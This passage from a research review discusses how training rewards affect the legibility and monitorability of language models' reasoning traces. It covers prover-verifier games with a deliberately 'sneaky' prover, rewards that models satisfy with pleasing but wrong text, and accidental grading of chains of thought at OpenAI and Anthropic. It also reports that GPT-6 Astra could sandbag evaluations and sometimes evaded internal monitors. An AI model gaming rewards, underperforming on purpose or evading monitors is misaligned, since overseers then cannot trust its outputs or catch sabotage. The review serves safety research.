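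GRPO reinforces a high-scoring trace whether the reasoning improved or the model added something that raises the judge's score. The extra section names in ReFIne's traces were one such addition. Copying the question into the trace would be another, and Yu and colleagues' stricter SR check guards against it. Rewards also led to repetitive text in FrameThinker and unreadable reasoning in one of Anwar and colleagues' runs. A better judge would catch some of these problems, but the judges in C2-Faith often failed to detect missing steps.

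### Training solutions that people can check

Written steps can also become unreadable when only the final answer is rewarded. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level word problems with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

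Their remedy, checkability training, uses a large model called the prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller one called the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do.

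Both models start each round from their original parameters. Only the verifier's training examples change, so it trains on more of the solutions that fooled earlier verifiers.

The prover's reward depends on whether the verifier's score is above average for that problem and role. The table shows the reward for solutions that score 0.6 above or below the average:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
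|---|---|---|
| Correct, above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct, below average | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues give the helpful prover a lower reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that succeeds. They got worse results when they put correctness first. In that version, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool the verifier in later rounds. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the style without learning to judge correctness. They also say they may not have found the best settings for that version.

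Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and it got far more problems right. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone. Against verifiers that had used a thousandth of the prover's training compute, this could push accuracy below 20% in the early rounds, so the prover was writing convincing solutions that were mostly wrong. These verifiers didn't resist until the fourth round of retraining. Verifiers ten times larger resisted every attack after the first round, within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

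The verifier can be too large or too small. When it matched the prover in size, it did not become more robust over the training rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. The method also relies on known answers, which are available for word problems but not for many other tasks.

Even when checkability training works, it produces a trace that resembles a tutor's explanation. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can verify that a solution is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. They suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy lost through this training, by keeping its reasoning separate from the proof it shows the reader. A developer could then train only the proof for clarity.

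### Rewarding a model's report of its own confidence

It is harder for a model to satisfy a reward with merely pleasing text if the reward compares the text with what the model does. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied this to statements of confidence in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their models wrote answers without a separate thinking stage and attached a confidence score to each sentence. To check the scores, the researchers sampled many responses to the same question and measured how consistently those responses supported each sentence. If a model gives "The shelf holds 34 books" a confidence of 0.9, but only 60% of its other responses agree, the score is too high. A model that always answers 36 should report high confidence in 36, even if that answer is wrong.

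The models first learned the format from examples. The reward then combined the match between reported and measured confidence with accuracy, a match between confidence and accuracy, and adherence to the format. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO on this reward, without the division by the standard deviation, with a version that also scores self-assessment. In the second version, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores will fall within 0.10 of the measured values, and a program calculates

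Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response has an above-average confidence match, the program multiplies the part of its advantage that comes from that match by 1 + Z. If three of four scores are close enough, the actual share is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 then gives a multiplier of 2, and a poor prediction of 0.25 still gives 1.75.

The table shows how well reported confidence matched measured confidence on ten sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

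| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Trained with such a reward, the Qwen model learned to report its confidence on one kind of question but not in general. Ordinary GRPO raised its score from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA, the trivia questions used in training. Its score fell on six of the other nine sets, including HaluEval, a test about hallucinations, where it dropped from 0.54 to 0.20.

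Self-assessment prevented this, but in the example even a poor prediction receives most of the extra weight. Some of the gain may therefore come from a heavier reward for matching confidence to accuracy rather than from better self-assessment. For Llama, the version with self-assessment was also worse than ordinary GRPO at matching confidence to accuracy, with a Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.26 compared with 0.20.

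In another comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen questions, and its confidence match rose to 0.76 while its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. When the questions were instead chosen using the model's own ratings of how well it had expressed its confidence, accuracy was 57%. A model's reports can therefore come to match its behaviour while the behaviour gets worse, even when the reward includes accuracy.

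### How a reward on the output reaches the trace

A grader that reads only the final output can still change the trace, because the same parameters produce both and GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose the reward favours short, confident answers. Traces that discuss doubts at length tend to lead to hesitant answers, so those rollouts get lower rewards on average. Training then makes doubts rarer in the trace too.

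Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, calls this effect spillover in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and notes that researchers have observed it. Redwood also points out that a new model may inherit hard-to-monitor traces through supervised fine-tuning on outputs from earlier models. It finds it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading that OpenAI found.

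An earlier post, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, applies the idea to Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do. He suspects that they don't distinguish strongly between the thinking field and the output, and sometimes reason in the output, where graders see it. He presents this as a guess and gives no measurements.

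Output rewards can make traces more or less informative. Monitorability rose early in Xiong and colleagues' training but fell on some of Anwar and colleagues' tasks with loopholes. A ban on grading traces therefore removes one source of pressure on them but leaves the pressure from output rewards, whose effect depends on the task.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

The ban on grading traces is also hard to enforce. In 2026, OpenAI found through an automated check that some training runs for released models had exposed traces to graders. OpenAI lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, and says that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its policy is still to avoid grading traces.

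Anthropic made similar mistakes. According to a Redwood Research post that cites Anthropic's own risk report, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Redwood adds that protecting traces was not a top priority for Anthropic because the safety claims in its risk report relied little on reading them. Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of training, but the post came out before OpenAI disclosed its own errors.

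Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of all examples contain a trace, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of examples, the chance is about 1%. To search for rare errors, a developer can automatically change the trace, keep the rest of the response the same, and check whether the reward changes.

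Finding out whether the grading did harm is harder. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its post and revised it in response to criticism. The main evidence in the final version is that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

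Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion but argues that these measurements could miss a small effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. If seeing the trace changed 1% of those scores, it would have affected 0.015% of training. Redwood guesses that the run used about ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, and several properties of the traces did not change. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI studied, but notes that training may change others faster, such as how often a model mentions goals its developers would not want it to have.

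OpenAI's assessment of its newest models has also become less optimistic. In December 2025, its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described the models' poor control over their traces as reassuring.

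Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary, unrelated text. The company stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

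The overview does not name a cause, so the decline is not evidence that rewards on the trace, or on the output, made Astra harder to monitor. Astra's architecture could also be the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal representations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing more text. The safety experts in the article feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, but they were not necessarily claiming that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it still aims to preserve monitorability, but that the results show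 the importance of auditing methods that don't depend on the trace.
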